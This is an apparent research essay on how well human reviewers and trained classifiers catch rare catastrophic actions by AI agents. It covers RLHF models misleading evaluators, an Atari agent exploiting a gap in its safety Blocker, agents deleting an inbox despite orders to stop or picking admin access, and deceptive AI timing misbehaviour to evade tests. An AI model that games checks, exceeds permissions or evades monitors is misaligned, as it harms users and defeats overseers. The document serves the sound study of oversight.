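An earlier experiment suggested that training an AI on people's approval can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested models trained to answer questions and write programs using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to prefer. People then evaluated the models' work. The researchers concluded that, because the reward was imperfect, the models learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when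 the answers were wrong.

They also rewarded the models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, this training didn't reward good explanations, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. People's approval therefore depended partly on how persuasive an answer was.

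Later work has moved from single answers to agents. Dissanayake's team planted the silent defects, so nobody had trained the agent to get those mistakes past a reviewer, and people still missed most of them. Other researchers have studied agents that an attacker has taken over. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such an agent could deceive 303 people in nine everyday and professional settings. According to Hossain and colleagues, the result was that people rarely notice. Li's team concluded that warnings work best when they interrupt what someone is doing and are easy to check.

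### Why rare dangers are harder to notice

In most of these experiments, the bad cases were much more common than catastrophic actions should be:

| Study | What people checked | Share that was bad | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during a coding session | One per session | 86% | Not given |
| Hossain and colleagues | Office requests | 50% | 24–55% | 8–14% |
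| Yan | Everyday actions, approved one by one | 39% | 40% | 6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with silent defects | 33%, plus 33% with visible failures | 61% | Not given |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers from a web-browsing agent | 50% | 46% | 0–8% |

Research on visual search suggests that people would miss a larger share of harmful actions if those actions were rarer. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for targets in pictures missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

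Other researchers have found this effect, known as the low-prevalence effect, in many kinds of search, including among experienced people. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies of trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and of drivers who were less likely to notice hazards when hazards were rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not explain all of those misses.

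The effect is also difficult to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short periods with many targets, during which people were told whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had become more willing to report a target, not just better at seeing one.

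People may miss rare targets partly because they get bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and recorded how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

People reviewing an AI's actions probably have the same trouble staying attentive through thousands of harmless cases as people doing visual search, but the exact miss rates don't carry over because the tasks differ. Someone looking for a weapon in a picture of a suitcase knows roughly what a weapon looks like and decides within seconds, whereas an overseer may not know what form a catastrophic action will take and may have to work through several files to understand it.

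Experiments with agents show similar patterns. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after at least 50 other requests. By then the testers had seen a long run of harmless requests and were probably also tired, so the experiment can't separate the effects of rarity and fatigue. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but the results fit the finding that recent examples make people more alert, and suggest that the alertness may not last long.

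Even an overseer who stays alert will raise mostly false alarms. If ten of a million actions are catastrophic, an overseer who misses 10% of the catastrophic actions and flags 1% of the safe ones will flag nine catastrophic actions and about 10,000 safe ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

A second reviewer would then need about 92 hours to examine the flagged actions, at 33 seconds each, the median time with the best interface in Hossain's experiment. Catastrophic actions would still be rare among them, at less than one in 1,000. If the second reviewer missed 30% of the catastrophic ones, as Wolfe's participants did when targets appeared in 1% of pictures, the two reviewers together would catch only about six of the ten.

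The people in Hossain's experiment did worse than this overseer. With the best interface, they missed 24% of the unsafe requests and refused 14% of the safe ones. At those rates, they would catch about eight of the ten catastrophic actions but also stop about 142,000 safe ones. No company would let its staff refuse one safe action in seven for long, so the staff would learn to approve more readily and would then probably miss more of the catastrophic actions.

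### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends instead of looking for independent evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the wider concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that when machines take over routine work, people become supervisors but lose the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later studies found that people watch reliable systems less closely, and that how much they rely on a system depends on their workload, their trust in it and its reliability.

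This research applies quite directly to AI agents, because an agent that requests approval for an action is also recommending it. An AI's good record makes people less inclined to check its work. One of 12 regular users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking an AI's work carefully at first and then becoming "mindless" once it was doing a good job. Checking less is a sensible way to save effort if the worst mistake wastes an hour, but it is dangerous if the system can cause a catastrophe after 99,999 harmless actions, because those actions will have given the overseer reason to trust it.

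An agent's explanation can also lead people to trust it. In another experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A reasonable process can still go wrong at one step, and people who read a summary of it may never look at that step.

Older research on automation often studied systems that did one narrow job, such as giving a warning. An AI agent does many different jobs, so its record on one kind of task may be a poor guide to its performance on another. Unlike an ordinary alarm, it can also change its behavior when it detects that someone is watching. An overseer might therefore be wrong to trust a deceptive AI even if its record is reliable.

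### Adding more reviewers

A company could also have several people check each action, but as with AI reviewers, this helps only if they miss different actions. Three people who each miss 20% of catastrophic actions together miss 0.8% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones.

Reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some actions are harder for everyone. In Dissanayake's study the average miss rate was 61%, so three independent reviewers might be expected to all miss about 22% of the defects. But only 8% of the participants who faced the hardest defect fixed it. Three such people would all miss it about 78% of the time, even if they worked separately. The average therefore greatly overstates how much extra reviewers would help against that defect.

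Anthropic's figures show a similar overlap between the errors of people and those of its automated check. The testers refused 137 (15%) of the 937 commands that the check blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 that it let through. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. A person would therefore have missed most of the commands that the check missed, perhaps because those commands looked more harmless.

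Reviewers may also rely on each other. An engineer who knows that two colleagues will review the same change has less reason to check it carefully. A company can reduce this by hiding reviewers' verdicts from each other and giving each reviewer a different part of the problem, such as the data an action touches or the permissions it changes. This makes shared mistakes less likely, but the reviewers will still miss a danger that none of them understands.

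### Real incidents

Agents have already taken harmful actions outside experiments, and people have not always had the chance to inspect those actions first. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without waiting for permission, and it continued after she noticed and told it to stop.

At Anthropic, the agent has mistakenly deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and has tried to change a live database. The company collected 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action at the time or it had been flagged afterwards. Anthropic attributed these incidents to overeagerness rather than to an AI pursuing its own aims.

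In August 2026 Anthropic described three more actions inside the company. In each case the automated check, not a person, noticed the problem before the action ran:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. The sign was the destination.
- During a long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and to delete resources that hundreds of processors were using for training. The sign was the destructive commands themselves.
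- An employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The sign was the mismatch between the request and the permission.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe in the technical sense. The lost messages harmed one person, and the check stopped the three actions in time. All of these incidents were also noticed, so we can't tell from them how many others went unnoticed.

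The billing case is closest to Shlegeris's example because the agent would have gained control that nobody meant to give it. Anyone who compared the role with the task could have seen the problem, but someone approving their fiftieth request of the day might not have compared them.

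## Whether human judgments can be turned into a classifier that catches rare cases

Overseers who read requests all day get tired and miss things, and even if they didn't, they couldn't keep up with a widely used AI system. In the experiment with office requests, the median judgment took 33 seconds with the best interface. At that rate, judging 100 million actions would take about 917,000 hours, or a year's work for about 460 people.

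Developers can have people judge a small share of an AI's actions, then use those judgments to train a classifier that detects catastrophic actions. But catastrophic actions are so rare that people may find very few examples to train it on.

### Replacing the overseer in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with AI agents that were learning to play Atari video games. The agents used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns from the rewards it gets. Such an agent normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is catastrophic. The researchers therefore put a person between the agent and the game:

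1. The person looked at the screen and at the move the agent had chosen.
2. If the move was catastrophic, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
3. The researchers recorded each situation, the agent's move and whether the person had blocked it.
4. After about four and a half hours, they paused the game and trained a classifier, which they called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
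5. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours while the agent went on learning.

The researchers slowed the game down for the human overseer and ran it at full speed for the Blocker. They cared much more about misses than about false alarms, so they had the Blocker stop even moves it scored as only slightly likely to be catastrophic.

Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so they picked one outcome in each game to treat as one:

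| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 1 per 200 without oversight |

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

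Two of the researchers acted as overseers, and they didn't need to be good at the games. An agent could avoid all of these catastrophes at the last moment, so the overseers only had to notice when one was about to happen. A truck speeding on a slippery road is harder to oversee, because by the time the danger is obvious it may be too late to brake. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, by Owain Evans, one of the researchers, suggests that overseers could block actions well before they become dangerous. Blocking early leaves room for human error and may also give the classifier a simpler rule to learn.

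Saunders and colleagues also tried giving agents a large penalty for each catastrophe without blocking the move. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely. They seemed to forget the penalty after avoiding catastrophes for a while. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

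In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it with other agents, including one they had rewarded for causing catastrophes. But in Road Runner, an agent got past an early version of the Blocker. Dying at the right moment in that game makes the player repeat part of the first level, where an agent can earn more points than on the harder second level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, in a corner of the screen that looked different from most of the Blocker's training examples. The agent then died almost as often as one with no oversight.

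The agent found a gap in the classifier by trying moves at random and repeating the ones that earned points, without any plan to deceive anyone. A classifier that works well when first installed can therefore fail later, because training rewards the agent for any profitable catastrophe that the classifier lets through.

### The cost of waiting for rare cases

Saunders and colleagues calculated how long a person would have to watch an agent to collect enough examples:

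overseer's time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Multiplying these gives about 4.4 hours of the person's time.

The Pong agent started as a beginner that often made catastrophic moves. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that made so few attempts, the person would have had to watch for about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour days, to train the Blocker, even though it only had to learn to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

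Saunders and colleagues estimated that in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, an agent might take 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, and that an overseer would need at least a year to watch them. Evans estimated about three years for 100 million observations. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more complicated settings.

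The same formula gives a much longer collection time for the actions of AI agents. If one action in a million is catastrophic and a person needs 33 seconds to judge each action, collecting 120 catastrophic examples would take 1.1 million hours. Safer agents produce catastrophic actions less often, so the examples needed to improve them further take even longer to collect.

Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the work. A person could watch only when the agent was near danger or in an unfamiliar situation, or could explain why an action was catastrophic so that the classifier learned more from each example. Evans also considered having people label recordings afterward, which would let them work through many frames at once and watch them in reverse to find what had caused a disaster, but some disasters would already have happened. The researchers also suggested looking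 for catastrophes instead of waiting for them, for example by training an agent in a simulation to cause as many as it could.

### Searching for the classifier's mistakes

Adversarial training makes this search systematic. To harden a catastrophe classifier, developers can repeat the following loop:

1. People label a set of examples as catastrophic or safe.
2. The developers train the classifier to predict those labels.
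3. Attackers, who may be people or programs, look for catastrophic examples that the classifier passes as safe.
4. Other people check that these examples really are catastrophic.
5. The developers add the new examples to the training data and train the classifier again.
6. The attackers try to beat the new classifier, and the loop continues until they can no longer find failures.

The attackers don't have to wait for a careless agent to do something catastrophic, and they can concentrate on cases the classifier gets wrong. Training on those cases improves the classifier more than training on many more cases it already gets right.

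Nobody can check a classifier on every possible input. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word sequences. A computer that checked a billion of these every second would need 10⁵¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Most of the sequences are nonsense, but nobody can know in advance that the classifier makes no mistakes on those.

Ziegler and colleagues give an example of a failure that attackers would probably never find. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a standard formula turns its input into a number that starts with 80 zeros in binary. About one input in 10²⁴ does this. Someone who studied the inside of the model might discover the rule and still be unable to produce a single input that sets it off. (A variant called relaxed adversarial training would let them report the rule instead.)

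The loop can therefore end either because the classifier has no failures left or because the attackers have run out of ideas. Ziegler's team used the injury experiment to measure how much the loop helps in practice.

### The injury experiment

The story generator was a language model that read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. A classifier about a tenth of its size then scored how likely the new sentence was to involve an injury. If the score was too high, the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

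Under the labelers' definition of injury, a sentence counted if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as serious as a bruise or cut and had to have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death also counted as injuries.

More than 100 people labeled examples, though 25 of them did over 95% of the work. Usually, only one person labeled each training example. When several people labeled an example and their votes tied, the researchers generally used the more cautious answer.

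The initial training set had 166,210 examples. Injuries were rare in the stories, so the researchers searched for likely ones, such as sentences that contained "sliced" and the name of a weapon but no food. This raised the share of injuries to 10%. They then attacked the classifier in three ways:

- **Writing by hand.** Contractors wrote stories that contained an injury but got a score below 5%. They could see the score change as they wrote. This produced 1,492 training examples.
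- **Automatic paraphrases.** GPT-3, a much larger language model, rewrote the contractors' examples with different names and details, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier passed. This produced 12,514 examples.
- **Rewriting with a tool.** Contractors started with an injurious sentence and edited it until the score fell. The tool highlighted the words that affected the score most and suggested replacements that would lower it. This produced 4,904 examples.

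People had to label all of these again, because an edit that lowered the score might also have removed the injury. Only 21% of the paraphrases were injurious. Ziegler told Filan that a program couldn't do this checking, because if the team had a model that could reliably recognize an injury, they would have used it as the classifier.

The researchers trained one classifier on only the initial examples and three more by adding the attacks one at a time. All four had the same number of training examples, so any improvement would come from better examples rather than more of them.

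The researchers also had to choose a cutoff score above which the filter would reject a sentence. People compared the generator's sentences in pairs, and the researchers chose the lowest cutoff that left the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. The cutoffs were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter rejected even a sentence that the classifier scored as 99.7% likely to be harmless.

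### Results on ordinary stories

The researchers tested the classifiers on about 100,000 new examples. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that filtering with the first classifier reduced the share of sentences with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000.

They couldn't calculate this figure from the classifier's miss rate alone, because the generator produces new sentences until one passes. Suppose the classifier misses one injury in 1,000. In a peaceful scene where 2% of the generator's sentences contain an injury, about 1 accepted sentence in 49,000 will contain one. In a battle scene where 95% do, the classifier rejects most sentences, and each new attempt is another chance to miss an injury. About 1 accepted sentence in 54 will contain one. The researchers therefore gave more weight to stories in which the generator needed many attempts.

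Ziegler and colleagues' final version, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, omits the 0.003% estimate from its main text and reports how many injuries each classifier missed. The first classifier missed two out of 2,447, and the three that had also trained on attacks missed three, two and two. Adversarial training therefore made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The first classifier's miss rate was low mostly because of the strict cutoff, which also caused its many false alarms.

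### Results against attackers

The researchers also measured how long contractors needed to find a sentence that fooled each classifier:

| | First classifier | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made the attackers' job about twice as hard, and the injuries they got past the hardened classifier were somewhat milder or less direct. But attackers with the tool still needed less than half an hour, only six minutes more than contractors without the tool had needed against the original classifier.

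The tool's effect turned out to be smaller than first reported. The earlier version of the paper said that it made attacks ten times faster, based on an informal test with one contractor. This contractor found a successful example every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it. In the later comparison, the tool made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, which Redwood Research rounded to twice as fast. A single success in the earlier test without the tool can't give a reliable rate, and the contractor also found working without it very frustrating.

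Deliberate attacks still found mistakes far more efficiently than random testing. The first classifier missed two injuries in about 100,000 ordinary examples, so people had to label about 50,000 examples to find each mistake. That would take 139 hours at ten seconds per label, while a contractor with the tool could find a mistake in 13 minutes.

Ziegler linked each kind of test to a way a deceptive AI might misbehave. The AI might wait for a clear sign that it was no longer in training, and developers would have to recreate that sign to catch it. Attacks on the classifier are a rough test of this case. Or the AI might misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so in training but probably would during much longer use. Tests on ordinary examples correspond to this second case. The experiment showed a modest improvement on the attacks and none on the ordinary examples.

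### Redwood's later verdict

A few months after announcing the results, Redwood wrote that its original post had been too positive. The team had hoped to build a system that never described an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and admitted that the work "fell well short of that target". The classifier still made mistakes on randomly chosen stories, and training it on attacks had not made those mistakes less frequent.

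The classifier also still missed injuries that a person would recognize immediately. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below even the strict cutoff.

Redwood suggested several reasons for the weak results:

- The classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 attack examples. With a cutoff of 50%, it passed more than 99% of a set of tool-assisted rewrites, although people had labeled most examples of this kind injurious.
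- The contractors mostly produced borderline cases, because the researchers had asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The classifier therefore got little practice with obvious injuries in misleading surroundings.
- The team retrained the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could keep repeating tricks that worked.

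Redwood also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the attacks. If the contractors' rewrites often had odd phrasing, for example, the classifier could catch more of them by flagging odd phrasing, without getting any better at recognizing injuries. More frequent retraining might have helped, because the contractors would have had to write examples that looked like ordinary stories.

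The team thought its results showed that developers who make many mistakes shouldn't expect to end up with a robust classifier. It also thought they were weak evidence of what a better experiment would achieve, so it did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. That seems fair, since the experiment used a small model and one set of attacks. Still, injuries in stories are much easier to recognize than hidden backdoors, so a failure on this task is a bad sign for classifiers that have to catch catastrophic actions.

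### Telling a bad classifier from bad labels

A classifier may miss a catastrophic action because it failed to learn from people's labels or because those labels were wrong. Developers need to know which, because a larger model or more examples can help with the first problem but won't correct the labels.

Labeling mistakes caused much of the failure in Road Runner, which at first looked like the classifier's fault. Saunders and colleagues found the mistakes in the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had trained on, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few wrong labels can do this much damage when catastrophes are rare, because the mislabeled frames may be a large share of the examples that show what a catastrophe looks like.

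In the injury experiment, the classifier was clearly wrong to give the obvious death a score of 0.10%. The misses on ordinary stories are less clearly the classifiers' mistakes. The four classifiers missed four different sentences in total, and Ziegler and colleagues considered only one of these clearly injurious. It mentioned a character who had died, and the classifier trained on all three attacks caught it. In another, someone tells a character that he didn't look so good the last time they met, which might mean that he had been injured or just drunk.

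The labelers also disagreed with each other much more often than the classifiers missed an injury. Two people labeled each ordinary test example, and a third decided the 391 cases (0.39%) where they disagreed. If the third person had wrongly called two injuries harmless, and the first classifier had passed both, that classifier would actually have missed four injuries instead of two. On the attackers' examples, the labelers disagreed 10.2% of the time.

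A misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labelers made this worse. People who labeled the training examples could answer "Unsure", but people who labeled the test examples were told to answer only "Yes" or "No", even when a sentence was unclear. As a result, many borderline attack examples were labeled "Yes". If a classifier passed one of these, it was counted as a miss, even if half the labelers would have passed it too.

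Developers can find some labeling mistakes by reviewing the cases where the classifier's output differs from the label, as Saunders and colleagues did with individual frames. A classifier that has learned the right rule from thousands of correct labels may correctly classify the occasional mislabeled example.

Training a classifier on human judgments doesn't work when people make the same mistake every time, because the classifier learns the mistake and its outputs always match the wrong labels. Examples from attackers won't help either if the people who check them make the same mistake, because the checkers will reject a real backdoor as a failed attack.

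### Classifiers that guard deployed models

AI companies now use classifiers like these outside the laboratory. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

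The company's researchers wrote a set of rules, or constitution, that lists what the model may and may not discuss, rather than asking people to label thousands of dangerous answers. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, and other programs translated and rephrased them. The researchers trained the classifiers on the results along with ordinary harmless text. They also had a model invent new attacks and added these to the training data, which automates part of the adversarial loop.

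This avoids most of the human work that Saunders and colleagues had calculated, because a model can quickly write many examples and nobody has to wait for a rare case to occur. But each example gets its label from the instruction that produced it, and a person may never have read it. If the model misapplies a rule, it can produce thousands of mislabeled examples. It might also refuse to write a dangerous answer, and the refusal would then enter the training data labeled as dangerous. The researchers used another model to remove such refusals.

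Anthropic tested an early version by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, none of them found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, though they did extract some harmful information. This version also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical one and tested it automatically. The new version refused more than 95% of attacks not seen in training, compared with 14% for a model without the classifiers. It increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

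*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that is more accurate and needs less computation. One change was to judge each answer together with the request that led to it, because some answers look harmless out of context. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against this design and 13 in 695,000 against the older one. The newer design's rate is about half the older one's, though two cases are too few to measure it precisely.

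Judging the full exchange took about 50% more computation than the older system, so the researchers divided the work between two classifiers. A small one checks everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one, which makes the final decision. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because they only trigger a check by the larger one. In the latest version, the first check is a very simple classifier that uses internal signals the model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

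The latest version needs about one-fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that judged full exchanges. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with the earlier system's rate of 0.38%. At ten million requests a day, that is 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. The false-alarm rate may be lower than 0.05%, since some of the flagged requests were presumably dangerous. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts working outside the reward program had found such methods against the previous version, but only with a lot of effort and automated tools.

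These figures come from the company that makes the system, and they concern an easier problem than catching catastrophic actions. Sharma and colleagues mainly want to stop methods that work on nearly every question, because an untrained person would need many correct answers to build a weapon. If each of ten answers had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all ten would be about one in ten trillion. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a trick that works on one question often works on others, so the testers looked for such tricks. But an AI that opens a backdoor in its own datacentre may need to get past the classifier only once, and a 5% miss rate is far too high for that case.

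Classifiers that judge agents' actions have less published evidence behind them. One of them, the automated check in Claude Code, missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Sharma and colleagues say developers could extend the method to misaligned models by rewriting its rules. But a forbidden action is harder to describe than a forbidden topic, because the same command can be routine on one machine and disastrous on another. The classifier would need a good deal of information about the machine as well as the command.

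Robotics researchers have continued the Atari approach more directly. *UniIntervene++* (2026) replaces the person who watches a robot learn with a second AI system, which decides when to step in, what the robot should do instead and when to give back control. This system keeps learning along with the robot, whereas the Atari Blocker learned from a fixed set of recordings. Continued learning may help when the robot starts behaving in ways nobody has seen before, as the Road Runner agent did after 16 million frames. A person can still take over from both systems.

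## How reliable recognition must be to rule out rare failures

A judge who approves each action before it runs has to catch nearly every catastrophe, because a single miss lets one through. Developers testing a system before release can manage with a weaker judge, because catching even one catastrophic action is enough for them to know not to release the system. If the judge flags nothing, the system may be safe, but the judge may also have missed its failures, or the test may have been too short for any to occur.

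### What a test without flags can show

Suppose developers pick n actions at random from those the system takes in ordinary use. A share p of the system's actions are catastrophic, and the judge catches a share s of those, so each action has a probability ps of being a catastrophe that the judge flags. If the judge never flags a safe action, the probability of a test without flags is:

(1 − ps)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nps)

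The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a test without flags would have only a 5% chance of happening. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when nps = 3. The bound is therefore:

p ≤ 3 / (ns)

If a perfect judge flags nothing in a million actions, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, which allows up to 30 failures in ten million actions. If the judge catches only a tenth of catastrophes (s = 0.1), the bound is 3 in 100,000, which allows up to 300 failures in ten million actions. If the judge catches none (s = 0), there is no bound, because it would flag nothing even if every action were catastrophic.

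Developers can make up for a weak judge with a longer test, as long as the judge catches some catastrophes. But even a perfect judge can't rule out very rare failures in a test of reasonable length. If a system will take ten million actions, keeping the chance of any catastrophe below 1% requires a failure rate below one in a billion. To be confident that the rate is that low, developers would need a perfect judge to examine three billion actions, 300 times as many as the system will take, and flag none. A judge who catches a tenth of catastrophes would have to examine 30 billion.

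The developers also need to know s, and estimates from planted test cases may be misleading. A judge might catch half of the backdoors that contractors plant but only one in 1,000 of those that a capable AI would write. Developers who used the first figure would calculate a bound 500 times too low.

### How false alarms hide real failures

Real judges sometimes flag safe actions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a judge raises about 1,000 false alarms in a million actions. If 1 in 100,000 actions is catastrophic and the judge catches all ten, the total rises to about 1,010 flags. But the number of false alarms typically varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) from one test to the next, so a total of 1,010 is no evidence that any of the actions were catastrophic.

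A longer test makes the random variation smaller relative to the total. But a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1.01 in 1,000 and no catastrophes to find would produce the same number of flags, so the developers would have to know the false-alarm rate to within 1%. They can't learn it that precisely without finding out which flags are false.

They can do this by rechecking every flag. At 33 seconds each, as in the office-request experiment, 1,010 flags would take about nine hours. But the second check can also dismiss real catastrophes. If the first judge catches half of them and the second confirms only a fifth of those, s is 0.1, and a million actions without a confirmed flag are again consistent with 300 failures in ten million.

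### Why a small chance of recognition can matter

ARC's hope of using a weak judge to tell a benign system from a deceptive one, which behaves well during testing so that it can cause harm later, rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A deceptive system has to work out whether it is being tested. However good it is at this, it will probably make a mistake occasionally and attempt a catastrophe during a test.
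2. If the judge has some chance of recognizing the attempt, the system has some probability of setting off the judge, however small.
3. Catastrophic actions are so complex that a benign system almost never takes one by accident.
4. Developers who can estimate how often each system would set off the judge will therefore get a much higher figure for the deceptive one.

For example, if a deceptive system mistakes a test for real use once in a million actions, and the judge recognizes one in 1,000 of the catastrophes the system then attempts, the judge would flag one in a billion of its actions. For a benign system, the judge might flag one in 10²⁰. Even if both estimates were wrong by a factor of 1,000, developers could still tell the two systems apart.

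The deceptive system might instead misbehave at random, as Ziegler suggested. If it does so once in a billion actions, a perfect judge has about a 1% chance of catching it in a test of ten million actions, but the system will cause about ten catastrophes in ten billion actions of ordinary use. A good estimate of its failure rate would reveal the danger that sampling would probably miss.

The argument fails if the system attempts only catastrophes that it knows the judge cannot recognize. Better estimates wouldn't help then, because the judge would flag the system no more often than it would flag a benign system.

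It also fails if false alarms are more common than the deceptive system's mistakes. Developers may not be able to recheck flagged actions here, because they can estimate the probability of a flag without seeing any action that the judge flags.

### Estimating failures that never appear in a test

To estimate such small probabilities, ARC proposes studying the network's internal activity instead of searching for inputs on which it fails. A neural network works in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. If the judge is also a neural network, developers can join the two into a single network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. One version of the method then works like this:

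1. Describe the range of inputs the system will receive.
2. Approximate the activations in the first layer by their averages and by how they vary together.
3. Use this description to calculate a similar one for the next layer, and repeat to the end.
4. Read off the estimated probability that the final output is 1.

ARC gives an example of how developers could use a network's internal structure to estimate a tiny probability. Suppose the judge represents each action as a list of numbers and flags the action only if the list is "too large" in 20 specific directions at once. For each direction, developers find a feature of the system that makes the list too large in that direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could measure a probability that small by sampling, but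 a few thousand samples would be enough to measure how often each feature is active.

The calculation depends heavily on the features being independent. If all 20 were always active together, the true probability would be one in 100. A former ARC researcher makes this objection in *Low Probability Estimation*, using an AI that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts, multiplying gives a probability of eight in a trillion. But if the three always appear together, the true probability is two in 10,000, 25 million times higher. Whether they appear together depends on what people write, so developers can't find out just by studying the network.

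ARC answers that the estimate only has to use as much information as the AI itself has. An AI planning to cause a catastrophe must have some idea of when it will get the chance. The former researcher could never work out exactly what this standard means. If it means finding out what a deceptive AI expects to happen, the researcher thinks developers face the SmartVault problem again, where the AI knows something it doesn't report.

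The layer-by-layer method can also be wrong even when developers know exactly which inputs to expect. ARC gives the example of a network that calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of its input, calculates it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers match. The answers always match, so the probability that the network outputs 1 is 100%. But a method that doesn't track where the first answer came from treats the two answers as separate coin flips and estimates 50%.

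ARC considers this version fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly because it is easy to explain. It also admits that the general approach had not beaten methods based on importance sampling in its experiments. In importance sampling, researchers draw samples in which failures are more common, then give each failure less weight to correct for this. If they make a certain failure 1,000 times as common, for example, they count each one as a thousandth of a failure.

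Since then, ARC has concentrated on a narrower goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. It wants an algorithm that uses an explanation of a network's structure to estimate the network's average output, and that is always at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. It has made progress on simple cases such as networks with random settings. People wouldn't need to understand the explanation, which might be as large as the network and just as hard to follow. They would still depend on the judge, because the algorithm estimates how often the judge would call an action catastrophic.

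### Training against the estimate

Developers could also use these estimates to make a system safer. In ordinary adversarial training, attackers have to find a specific input on which the system fails. In relaxed adversarial training, they only have to describe a kind of situation in which it might fail:

1. The attackers describe a range of inputs for which the estimated probability of catastrophe is relatively high.
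2. The developers train the system to lower that estimate.
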